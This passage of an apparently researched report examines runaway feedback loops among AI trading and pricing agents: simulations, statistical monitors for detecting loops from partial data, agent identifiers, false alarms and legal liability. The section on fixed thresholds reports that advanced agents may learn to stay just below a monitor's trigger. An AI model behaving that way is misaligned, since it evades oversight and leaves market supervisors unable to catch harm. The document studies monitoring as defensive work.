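The agents' wealth ranking in the simulated town also looked more stable in short runs than in long ones. Its correlation with the starting ranking was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, but the ranking changed more in every 12-week run than in any two-week run.

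Results also go out of date quickly because operators replace their models. Hollbeck and colleagues repeated their tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Repeating a simulation for each major model release seems worthwhile, especially for a venue or regulator that has already built one.

Even then, simulated agents may learn less than deployed ones. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that language-model agents in such simulations don't acquire new strategies or tools that last through the run. A firm's agent might keep notes for months, and its operator will rewrite its instructions whenever it loses money. The gain in a real market could therefore drift in ways that a simulation with fixed agents never shows.

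A simulated crash is more informative than a calm simulation because it shows that a particular set of agents and rules is enough to cause a crash, which gives a venue a specific combination to look for. A calm run shows only that no crash occurred with those agents and rules. Neither result gives a good estimate of how often runaway loops will occur in practice.

### Testing a monitor with full records

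The town simulation nearly provides what a test of early detection would need. Regmi and colleagues recorded every transaction, price observation, conversation and action with its simulated hour, and released the records from all their runs. They used the records to explain the economy afterwards, but didn't test whether a monitor could have raised an alarm during a run.

The platform's circuit breaker, an automatic safeguard, acted quickly when a third model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, produced faulty requests that the server rejected. It stopped each of the six affected runs within four simulated hours. However, a stream of rejected requests is much easier to recognise than a loop in which every action succeeds.

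Failed invitations and failed uses of two related conversation tools made up about 80% of all failed actions, while only 4% of other actions failed. A monitor that tracked only the overall failure rate would have indicated a general problem with the agents' actions, even though most of the failures came from a single limit on conversations.

The released records could help researchers measure false alarms. In one set of runs, the number of tourists in town rose about 14-fold and fell again within 60 simulated hours. The cause was outside the agents' control, so any report of a runaway loop would have been a false alarm. Researchers could replay these runs hour by hour, giving a monitor only the data available at each point, and count its alarms.

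To test whether the monitor misses loops, the researchers would need to plant one in new runs. For example, they could have each of two cafés repeatedly set its price slightly above the other's, so that both prices grow by 5% an hour. A price that starts at 100 rupees would reach 200 in about 14 hours, and the researchers would measure how much sooner the monitor detected the loop. They could then repeat the test with part of the ledger hidden, such as one café's prices, to see how much longer detection took.

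## How to detect a loop from partial data

Few real monitors have a ledger as complete as the simulated town's. A seller may have only a rival's price, a broker only its own clients' orders, and a regulator only a daily total. The statistical method a monitor can use depends on which of these records it has.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning signs | One series, such as a price, over many rounds | Unrelated noise hides the loop |
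| Branching ratio | The times of events, or of a fair sample of them | Busy periods look like chain reactions |
| Correlation from totals | The agents' combined output, and the typical size of each one's | Opposite moves cancel out |
| Influence graph | Each agent's actions, under a stable identifier | Shared causes look like influence |

### Early-warning signs in one series

A few increasingly large price rises can reveal a fast runaway loop, but a loop with a gain only slightly above 1 takes longer to detect. A price that starts at $100 and grows by 5% a round reaches $115.76 after three rounds, while one that rises by a steady $5 reaches $115. Ordinary noise would hide that 76-cent difference. After ten rounds the difference is about $13, which is easier to notice.

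Two other signs can appear while the gain is still below 1, because deviations from normal get bigger and last longer as the gain approaches 1. Suppose that in each round a price keeps a fraction g (the gain) of its last deviation and receives a random shock with a variance of 1. The variance of its deviations is then 1/(1 − g²), and the correlation between one round's deviation and the next (the autocorrelation) is g. As g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3, and at 0.99 it is about 50. Researchers have mostly used these signs to look for approaching collapses in lakes, fisheries and the climate.

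The signs help only if the gain rises slowly. That may have happened on 6 May 2010, as buy orders gradually disappeared. But the fly-book loop had a gain of 1.27 as soon as both sellers' rules applied to the same title, so there was no earlier period in which the variance could have risen.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that the warning can also come very late when an observer's measurements mix the unstable part of a system with stable parts. Suppose an alarm goes off when the variance is 50% above its level at a gain of 0.5. It goes off at a gain of 0.71 if the observer measures only the loop, but at 0.96 if the measurements also contain unrelated noise with a variance of 20. An observer who ignores the noise will think the tipping point is further away than it is, and the lack of an alarm doesn't rule one out.

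Variance and autocorrelation sometimes fall before a sudden change instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which this happens because the range of stable conditions shrinks and the pull back to normal gets stronger. An observer therefore needs a reasonable model of the market to interpret either measure.

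### Chain reactions among events

Trades, posts and retries are separate events, so an observer can estimate how many of them were set off by earlier ones. The usual tool is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of events that come from outside, the sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and φ describes how an event's influence fades. Adding up one event's influence over all later times gives the branching ratio:

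n = ∫₀^∞ φ(u) du

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly, so it works like a loop gain. If n is 0.9, each event from outside leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 events in total, counting itself. When n is below 1 and the rate of outside events, μ, is constant, n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, as *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains.

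Researchers disagree about the value of n in financial markets. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) estimated it for S&P 500 futures from 1998 to 2011 and found that it stayed close to 1. Taken literally, this means that nearly all price changes were reactions to earlier ones and that the market was always close to runaway feedback.

Earlier work found lower values of n that rose over the years, which might suggest that trading algorithms were making the market less stable. Hardiman and his co-authors argue that the rise came from fitting a model with a short memory to half-hour windows. When they applied that method to artificial data with n fixed at 1, the estimates were below 1 and rose steadily.

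*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) argues that estimates near 1 can be an error. If the background rate varies, a model with a constant background rate will fit busy periods as chain reactions.

A shortcut for estimating n shows how large this error can be. In a Hawkes process, the number of events in a long window has a variance equal to its mean divided by (1 − n)², so

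n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Suppose traders never react to one another, but news makes some periods busier, so half of all ten-minute windows average 100 trades and the other half average 200. The overall mean is 150 and the variance is 2,650, which gives n ≈ 0.76. Someone using the formula would wrongly conclude that chain reactions caused about three quarters of the trades.

The estimated branching ratio, n, also depends on the length of the window. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) found that n rose over the years with a fixed window but stayed constant when the window was halved every 18 months to keep up with faster trading.

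*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from the Chicago exchange, treats a fit of exactly 1 as a sign of a changing background, a wrong model or a numerical problem. That seems the safer reading. A monitor could still apply the same estimator to similar hours on different days. A jump from 0.6 to 0.8 would be worth investigating even if neither estimate is accurate.

The branching ratio also doesn't show whose events triggered whose. A fund that splits one large sale into thousands of small orders produces a long chain of related trades without any loop between operators. An exchange can remove such chains because it knows which account placed each order, but an outsider with only the public record of trades can't.

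### Estimating the gain from a sample

Most observers have only some of the events, which biases the usual estimate of the gain. In the simplest model, activity in one period is on average m times the activity in the previous period, plus a steady input from outside, and m is the branching ratio. With complete data, regressing each period's activity on the previous period's gives a slope of m. When observers have only a small fraction of the events, random gaps flatten the slope, and the system looks much more stable than it is. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) calls the usual estimate severely biased in this situation.

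*Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016) corrects the bias with regressions over several time gaps. Sampling shrinks all the slopes by the same factor, so the ratio of each slope to the one before still gives the gain, m. Suppose a broker that handles a small share of a market's orders finds slopes of 0.18, 0.162 and 0.146 over gaps of one, two and three minutes. Each slope is about 0.9 times the one before, so the true gain is about 0.9, not the harmless 0.18 that the first slope alone suggests.

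This is encouraging for parties that see only a small part of the system, but the method was developed for nerve cells and epidemics, and a broker's clients are rarely a random sample of a market. It also assumes steady outside input, which is the main weakness of the Hawkes estimates too. The slopes also get smaller when a broker sees less of the market. With 1,000 observations, a slope has a margin of error of roughly 0.06, so a broker whose first slope was 0.02 would need far more observations.

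### Correlation from totals

Agents that move together leave a trace in their total, even if the similarity between any two of them is too weak to notice. Suppose N agents each put out a number, such as the value of shares they buy or sell in a day. If each number has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the total is

N s² (1 + (N − 1) r)

The first part is the variance that N independent agents would produce. The second part grows with the number of pairs, so even a small r matters in a large group. With N = 100, s = 1 and r = 0.05, the variance is 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 595, compared with 100 if the agents were independent.

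Two operators comparing their logs would need about 1,600 days of data, or more than six years of trading, to distinguish this correlation of 0.05 from zero with reasonable confidence. Someone with only the daily total could detect the correlation in a month. Over 20 days, the measured variance of the total would typically be between about 70 and 130 if the agents were independent, so a figure near 595 would stand out. A clearing house or payment firm could calculate this without examining any single agent.

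Rearranging the formula gives the number of independent agents that would vary as much, relative to their size, as these 100 do. That number is 100/5.95, or about 17.

A serious weakness of net totals is that opposite moves cancel out. Suppose 50 agents tend to buy when another 50 sell, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and −0.5 between the groups. If each agent's variance is 1, the variance of the total is 50, half of what independent agents would produce, although the agents are strongly linked. High-frequency traders did something similar in the flash crash, trading 27,000 contracts with hardly any change in their combined holdings. Separate totals for purchases and sales would help.

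A high correlation between agents' trades doesn't prove there is a loop, since agents that react to the same news also make similar trades. To find a loop, an observer also has to check whether the agents' trades move the price and whether those price changes then affect their trades.

### A simulated market of automated advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) builds a warning measure from these two links. Kohli simulates wealth management in which each client has an AI agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks their risk and trades. The agents trade 20 US shares. The shares' underlying returns are drawn from real data for 1990–2022, and the agents' trades move the prices further.

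The risk checks create the loop. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices swing more than usual. About 30% have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's investment in shares after a 15% loss from its peak. Both kinds of selling lower prices and raise volatility, which can trigger more selling.

Kohli measures the damage by the five-day fall in the share index that the agents cause in the worst 1% of periods. This fall was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk every day caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly.

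Ordinary volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching for rising variance in the index would have missed the problem.

In the model, the loop usually stayed well short of running away because selling four times as much moves a price only about twice as far, so the gain falls as selling grows. But in a variant where the same trade could move prices up to three times as far during market stress, the loop ran away in one of three simulated economies.

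Kohli's results also suggest that shared risk rules contribute more to market-wide falls than reliance on the same model does. One provider has about 80% of consumer chatbot use, and at that concentration the agents' views were so correlated that they amounted to those of only two independent investors. Yet spreading the clients across ten equal providers had no measurable effect on market-wide falls. Similar views mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another, while the risk rules made them sell everything at once. The worst falls shrank by 63% when the rules' settings were varied, trades were spread over five days and the agents' trading was capped during a rush.

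Provider diversity did help when one provider failed. Misleading information that reached only the dominant provider's agents lowered the index by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

### The fragility index

A supervisor can't inspect every agent's rules, so Kohli's index uses only the agents' total trades, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices:

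fragility = Y σ √q / (1 − κ)

σ is the daily volatility of the share index, q is the typical size of the agents' daily net trade as a share of normal volume, and Y is a price-impact factor. The loop gain, κ, is the product of two regression slopes, one measuring how far prices move when the agents trade and the other how much the agents trade after prices move. For example, if a 1% fall in prices leads the agents to sell 2% of a day's volume, and those sales lower prices by another 0.1%, the gain is 0.1. With Y = 1, σ = 1% and q = 4%, the formula gives an index of 0.2%/(1 − 0.1), or 0.22%.

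To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with widely varying rules, calculated each measure from the first half of a run and used it to predict the worst falls in the second half. These are the results for 80 economies that had played no part in fitting the predictions:

| Measure | Variation in the worst falls that it predicted |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 56% |
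| Size of the agents' total trades | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation between agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 1% |
| Concentration of model providers | None |

Leaving the loop gain out of the index made no difference, so the index mainly measured how large the agents' joint trades were in a market that was already volatile. Kohli expects the gain to matter only when it is close to 1, which rarely happened in these economies. The index might be a good general warning of joint selling, but the test doesn't show that it can detect a runaway loop.

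Correlation between trades predicted almost nothing by itself. This is a reason for caution with the method of totals, because agents can be highly correlated and still trade too little to have much effect.

The test is also easier than a real one, because the index assumes the same relation between trades and prices that the simulation uses. Kohli acknowledges that the study uses no data on real agents' trades, which don't yet exist at scale, and that its simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models. The simulated market has no bonds or currencies, and no bargain hunters or arbitrage firms that could dampen the selling or get ahead of it. The agents' share of the market is an assumption.

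### Adding up trades without sharing them

Competing platforms won't share their clients' trades, but they may be willing to contribute to a total. In Kohli's scheme, each platform divides every client's net trade by that client's usual trade size, limits extreme values and adds up the results. The platforms then combine their sums by secure aggregation, which reveals only the grand total.

In a simplified example, three platforms have sums of 40, −10 and 25. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one platform adds to its sum and the other subtracts from its own. The platforms might then report 299, 577 and −821. A reader can learn nothing useful from any one of these numbers, but they still add up to 55, the correct total.

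Someone who knew everyone else's trades could learn something about one client even from a total. Kohli therefore adds random noise using differential privacy, which guarantees that including or removing one client hardly changes the published figures. As the number of clients grows, the noise needed to hide one client stays the same size, while the swings of a correlated total grow in proportion to the number of clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting tested, the typical error in the estimated number of independent agents was 0.2%.

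The same noisy total can trigger a circuit breaker that, unlike an exchange's halt, applies only to the agents. In Kohli's version, the breaker trips when the agents' combined trades exceed 20% of normal daily volume, then caps them at 10%. It reduced the worst falls by 41% with exact data, and did equally well with the noisy total when there were 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24%, and noise tripped the breaker on an extra 23% of days. The breaker is probably more sensitive to noise than the correlation estimate because it acts on a single day's figure, while the estimate averages five years of daily figures.

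This is the most concrete proposal so far for closing the monitoring gap between operators, and it doesn't require any party to have access to everyone's records. But it requires every large platform to take part, report honestly and know which of its trades come from agents. Kohli assumes that the aggregation works as designed and doesn't examine in depth what happens if platforms collude with whoever collects the total.

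### A graph of who influences whom

A total can suggest that a loop exists but can't show which agents are in it. To identify them, an observer needs an influence graph, which has an arrow from each agent to every agent that responds to it. The strengths of the arrows are the entries of the matrix A described at the beginning, so a complete graph would also give the gain.

An observer can estimate the graph by regressing each agent's next output on all the agents' current outputs. With 100 agents, each regression has 100 unknown weights, so it needs at least 100 rounds of data for a unique answer and several hundred for a reliable one. If the agents act once a day, some of them will be running on a new model before the observer has collected enough data. Records of which agents read or message each other make the task much easier, because they rule out most of the possible arrows.

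A shared cause can make one agent appear to influence another when it doesn't. If two agents both respond to a weather forecast and one always responds an hour sooner, the regression will show the faster one influencing the slower one. A loop can be detected even when one of its agents is missing from the data. If A influences B, B influences a hidden agent, and the hidden agent influences A, the data will still show A responding to B after a delay.

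*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends continuously monitoring an agent market's interaction graph to find critical agents, concentrations of power, possible routes for collusion, and clusters of agents that might together become much more capable than any one of them. As in *Virtual Agent Economies*, AI systems would do much of the monitoring, but weaker systems might have to oversee stronger ones, and how safe that is is not yet well understood.

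Outside a supervised market, there may be nobody to draw the graph. Reid and colleagues list some methods that could work without a central platform, such as detection from partial data and combining statistics across deployments, but say these are at an early stage.

### Why the graph needs agent identifiers

An influence graph is reliable only if it identifies the agents correctly. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and C influences A. If B uses a new account every day, the graph will show B as a series of short-lived agents, each with a day or two of data, and the loop may never appear. Treating two agents as one is just as bad. If A and B belong to different companies but share an account, some of their influence on each other will look like one agent responding to its own past actions.

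Tomašev and colleagues point out that operators can delete, restart or copy agents, and that agents can create sub-agents. They propose giving every agent in a market, and any agent it creates, a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its legal owner. Finding a loop requires only that each identifier is unique and stays the same. The owner's name is needed when someone has to contact the operator.

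*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes unique identifiers from partial ones, which narrow an agent down to a group. A partial identifier such as the name of the underlying model could help an observer check for model monoculture, but thousands of agents may share that name, so it can't serve as a point on the graph.

Agents on the web are often hard to identify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that only seven published the stable software labels and network addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser.

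The position inside companies is not much better. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Their review of existing standards, from April 2026, found that:

- SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, is ready for use but doesn't cover what an agent may do.
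- OAuth 2.0, which lets one program act for a user, handles a single step of delegation well but not a chain of agents.
- The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, leaves identity out by design.
- No standard covers an agent's whole life, from registration to retirement.

They also point out that anyone with a copy of a model can run many identical agents at once, so software alone can't guarantee that an identifier belongs to only one of them.

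Work on common standards is under way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on agent identity and authorisation, and in October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But marketplaces are still a long way from all using one system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), published the same month, reports that agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers in their own formats. An observer following one agent across two platforms would therefore still have to match the records by other means.

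Reid and colleagues see the lack of a trusted issuer of agent identifiers as a bigger problem than the technology. Websites solved a similar problem with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates automatically, but no one has the funding or standing to do the same for agents. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult without a central service in contact with everyone who might check it.

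### False alarms

Runaway loops are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace checks a million products a day and 100 of them are in a runaway loop. Its monitor catches 90% of the loops and wrongly flags 1% of the other products. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

A second check greatly increases the share of alarms that are real if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the marketplace briefly freezes one seller's price on each flagged product, and this test has the same error rates as the first. About 81 real loops and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the alarms are real. A second statistic calculated from the same price history would help much less, because a sudden shortage could cause false alarms in both.

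Real early-warning signs may be much less accurate than this monitor. Boettiger and Hastings, in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), found in simulations that an alarm based on variance and set to catch 90% of real cases had a false-alarm rate of 49%. At that rate, the marketplace would get about 490,000 false alarms a day.

Testing a monitor on famous crashes can make it look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had died out purely by chance. Many showed rising variance or autocorrelation shortly before extinction, because a run of bad luck produces both. Someone who studied only these cases would conclude that the signs had predicted the collapses, although conditions had never become more dangerous.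 Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which include runs without a collapse. Such experiments are easy to run in simulated agent markets.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest graded responses, from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents to pausing the whole market. A marketplace can tolerate thousands of mistaken rate limits on single products, but few mistaken shutdowns.

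### Fixed thresholds

A monitor can also become less accurate once agents adapt to it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or in this case agents, have a reason to target it. It can happen without any operator intending it, because an agent that learns by trial and error and is rewarded less whenever a breaker trips may settle on behaviour that doesn't trip it.

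They therefore want monitors to vary what they measure and to hide the trigger conditions from market participants, as financial auditors do. This goes further than randomising a breaker's threshold, because the agents also wouldn't know which quantity the monitors were measuring.

Measures based on totals are somewhat harder to evade than limits on individual agents. If 100 agents each stay just below an individual limit, their combined trades can still be far above normal, and no single agent controls the total. This protection is weaker if one operator runs most of the agents.

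Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a monitor works. An operator whose agents keep getting paused can't tell whether the rule is sensible, and researchers can't count the false alarms. A venue could solve part of this problem by publishing each rule and its alarms after replacing the rule.

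## Who is responsible when every agent worked as intended

An alarm is of little use if nobody has to act on it, and even a quick response doesn't settle who pays for the damage already done. A firm whose software is faulty usually has to fix it and pay for the harm, but when every agent did what its operator asked, these duties can fall on different parties or on nobody.

### Four responsibilities

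Being responsible for a loop can mean having to watch for it, report it, stop it, or pay for the harm. Society already separates these duties for other risks, though people often treat them as one. With house fires, the owner keeps a smoke alarm, any neighbour can call the fire brigade, the brigade puts the fire out, and an insurer pays.

| Responsibility | Fly book, 2011 | Flash crash, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
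| To watch | Amazon was best placed, but had no known duty to | Each exchange, for its own market |
| To report | Nobody had to, and Eisen wrote a blog post | Nobody did in time, and regulators collected records afterwards |
| To stop | Either seller or Amazon could have | The CME paused the E-mini, but no rule paused single shares on every exchange |
| To pay | Nobody is known to have lost money | People who had sold at bad prices, unless an exchange cancelled the trade |

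Large AI companies already divide responsibilities internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has each provider assign four of them: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A study published by the European Commission's digital department, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026), explains how to do this. If two teams each leave one of these responsibilities to the other, the provider's management can notice and fix it, but Profnath and bordeebook had no common management to do so.

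### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that officials are each responsible for the outcomes they helped to cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and that ignorance doesn't excuse those who should have known. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

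Both booksellers helped cause the price spiral, and apparently neither knew about it, so their responsibility depends on when they should have known. If the book started at $100, it would have cost about $204 after three days, and a seller with thousands of titles can hardly be blamed for missing that. After 40 days it would have cost about $1.35 million. By then the sellers were unaware only because they had no alert for absurd prices, which seems like their own fault.

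Thompson's officials also worked for one government, which could question them all and reorganise the office. Operators who have never heard of each other have no shared employer that could do the same.

Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold whoever made or runs a machine responsible for what it does, because that person can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict its behaviour, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

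A similar gap can arise when very simple agents interact. The fly-book programs didn't learn, but neither owner could have predicted what the two would do together.

One reply is to share responsibility without looking for fault. Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes that when interactions that are each morally neutral lead to harm, everyone in the network that caused it should by default be fully responsible, whatever they intended. Both booksellers would then be responsible for the whole price spiral. This seems harsh as a moral judgement on profnath, which only undercut its rival by 0.17%. It makes more sense as an incentive, because each seller would have a reason to check how its program was affecting the market.

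Another reply is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy an agent. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall argues that a manager who uses a highly complex trading engine has chosen it over a simpler model, and is responsible for the difference between the two if it causes a problem. This is a good answer to Matthias, because the manager could have chosen a more predictable program.

Hall's argument doesn't apply to the booksellers, because they had already chosen about the simplest rule possible. But it seems fair to hold them responsible for choosing to let their programs run unattended without a maximum price.

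### Several causes of one loss

Nobody is known to have bought the fly book at an inflated price, so this legal example uses an invented victim. Suppose a library's purchasing agent bought profnath's copy for $850, after nine rounds of repricing had raised it from $100, and the library wants the extra $750 back. A buyer who accepts a posted price usually has no claim, but assume here that the law treats the $750 as damage.

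Courts usually start with the "but for" test: they ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If either seller had left its price alone from the start, the library would have paid at most about $127. So by this test, each seller caused nearly all of the loss.

The "but for" test fails when many agents are involved. In the earlier example of 120 trading agents with a loop gain of 1.2, removing any one agent leaves a gain of 1.19, and the price keeps falling. Every operator could truthfully claim that the crash would have happened without its agent, so under the test no operator caused it.

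Courts have long dealt with simpler versions of this problem. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. Either fire alone might have done the damage. The court upheld the verdict against the railway because its fire was a material part of the cause.

*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) gives a more exact test. An act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. Any 101 of the 120 trading agents have a combined gain of 1.01, which is enough for a runaway loop, but any 100 have a gain of exactly 1, which is not. Each agent is therefore necessary to any group of 101 that includes it, so all 120 operators caused the crash.

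That seems right about causation, but in most cases the victim also has to prove that the defendant was careless. Undercutting a rival by 0.17% is hardly careless, though running a pricing program with no upper limit might be.

When several careless defendants cause one indivisible loss, the traditional rule is joint and several liability. The library could collect all $750 from either bookseller, and that seller could then ask the other to contribute. This protects the library if one seller has gone out of business. With 120 trading firms, however, victims could demand the full amount from the richest one, even if its agent did less than 1% of the selling. Many US states have restricted the rule because of this kind of unfairness.

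It isn't obvious how the two sellers should split the $750. If the split depends on how much each pricing factor contributed to the growth, bordeebook should pay all of it, because profnath's factor of 0.9983 lowered the price slightly each round. If it depends on whose participation was necessary, they should pay half each.

Market-share liability comes from a California case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold the same drug to pregnant women, and the women's daughters later developed cancer but couldn't show which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

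This rule doesn't help the library, which knows who both sellers are. Market share would also be an odd measure there, since neither seller was likely to sell any copies at those prices. The rule fits the 120 trading agents better, because a firm that did 5% of the selling could pay 5% of the losses. But an agent that sells into a falling market may be harmless until a hundred others do the same, whereas every pill was dangerous by itself. A share of selling would also charge firms that sold only because of the news. To separate them from firms whose agents were reacting to other agents, a court would need the kind of influence graph that nobody currently has.

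Markets sometimes cancel trades, which is simpler than awarding damages. Profnath received the library's extra $750, so reversing the sale would repay the library without anyone having to explain the loop. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. But the cutoff was arbitrary, since someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Cancellation can also hurt a trader who bought shares at a low price and resold them, if the purchase is cancelled but the resale stands.

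### Who could have avoided it most cheaply

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, suggests another way to decide who pays. To reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, the law should place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, without a court having to decide who was most at fault. That party will then take the precaution if it costs less than the harm.

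Several parties could have avoided the library's loss cheaply:

- Profnath or bordeebook could have set a maximum price in a few minutes.
- The library could have given its purchasing agent a spending limit.
- Amazon could have paused any price that rose tenfold in two weeks, which would have stopped this one after about ten rounds, at roughly $1,000.

A seller's price cap is probably the cheapest safeguard for one title, but Amazon's check is likely to be cheaper across millions of titles because Amazon needs to build it only once. However, Amazon knows less about each book. The seller is more likely to know if a rare first edition is really worth ten times last week's price.

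Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), proposing to place the cost on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. For a loop within one marketplace, that party is often the venue. It has the data and the power to act, and having to pay for the losses would give it a reason to look for loops if it lacks one.

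This is the most useful of the legal rules for runaway loops, but it has drawbacks. A venue that must pay for every loop it misses but not for unnecessary halts will halt too often. If it must pay only for loops it knew about, it may avoid looking for them. The rule also offers little help in open environments, where no party may be able to avoid the harm cheaply.

### Knight Capital

At Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, the fault was easy to find. On 1 August 2012 the firm started using new order-routing code, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to turn on the new code turned on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when it had sent enough. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over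 $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. When engineers tried to stop the trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse. So even within one firm, having the data and the power to act wasn't enough.

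The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that limit their financial exposure and block erroneous orders. Knight's controls hadn't done this, and in October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC didn't need to show how any other firm's software had reacted. There was also little dispute about who should bear the trading loss, because Knight had made the trades itself.

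Suppose the SEC investigated the 120 trading firms in the same way. Each firm's orders were correct, within its limits, and small compared with its capital. Each firm could have switched off its agent at any time. All 120 would pass, even though their agents together caused the crash.

Prosecutors could charge Sarao with a crime because he intended to cancel his orders, and they could challenge the agreement in RealPage's contracts. A feedback loop between honest, independent agents involves no deceit, agreement or faulty server.

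### Duties to look beyond one's own agent

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading go further than the market access rule. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms to prevent their systems from working in a way that could "create or contribute to a disorderly market". By that wording, a firm could be in breach even if its algorithm worked as designed. But the tests and monitoring described earlier cover only the firm's own trading, so the firm is responsible for its contribution to a disorderly market even though it can't see what other firms contribute.

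Article 48 of the same law requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move. This is the clearest existing duty to deal with the combined effect of many firms' algorithms, and it falls on the venues, which hold the records.

Outside finance, the most relevant law is the EU's AI Act. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of its requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

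| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, which may not be the operator. Article 73 has formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list it as an exception. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027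 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

Even after that, most of the loops described so far would fall outside it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading or setting shop prices. A serious incident has to involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Tacit collusion that costs each driver €1 a tank wouldn't qualify.

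A blackout might trigger a duty to report. Suppose several companies' agents manage parts of an electricity grid, qualify as high-risk safety components, and overcorrect for one another until the power fails. Each provider would have to report the blackout once it had established that its system was reasonably likely to be linked to it. Establishing this could be difficult, because each provider's logs might show its own agent acting correctly.

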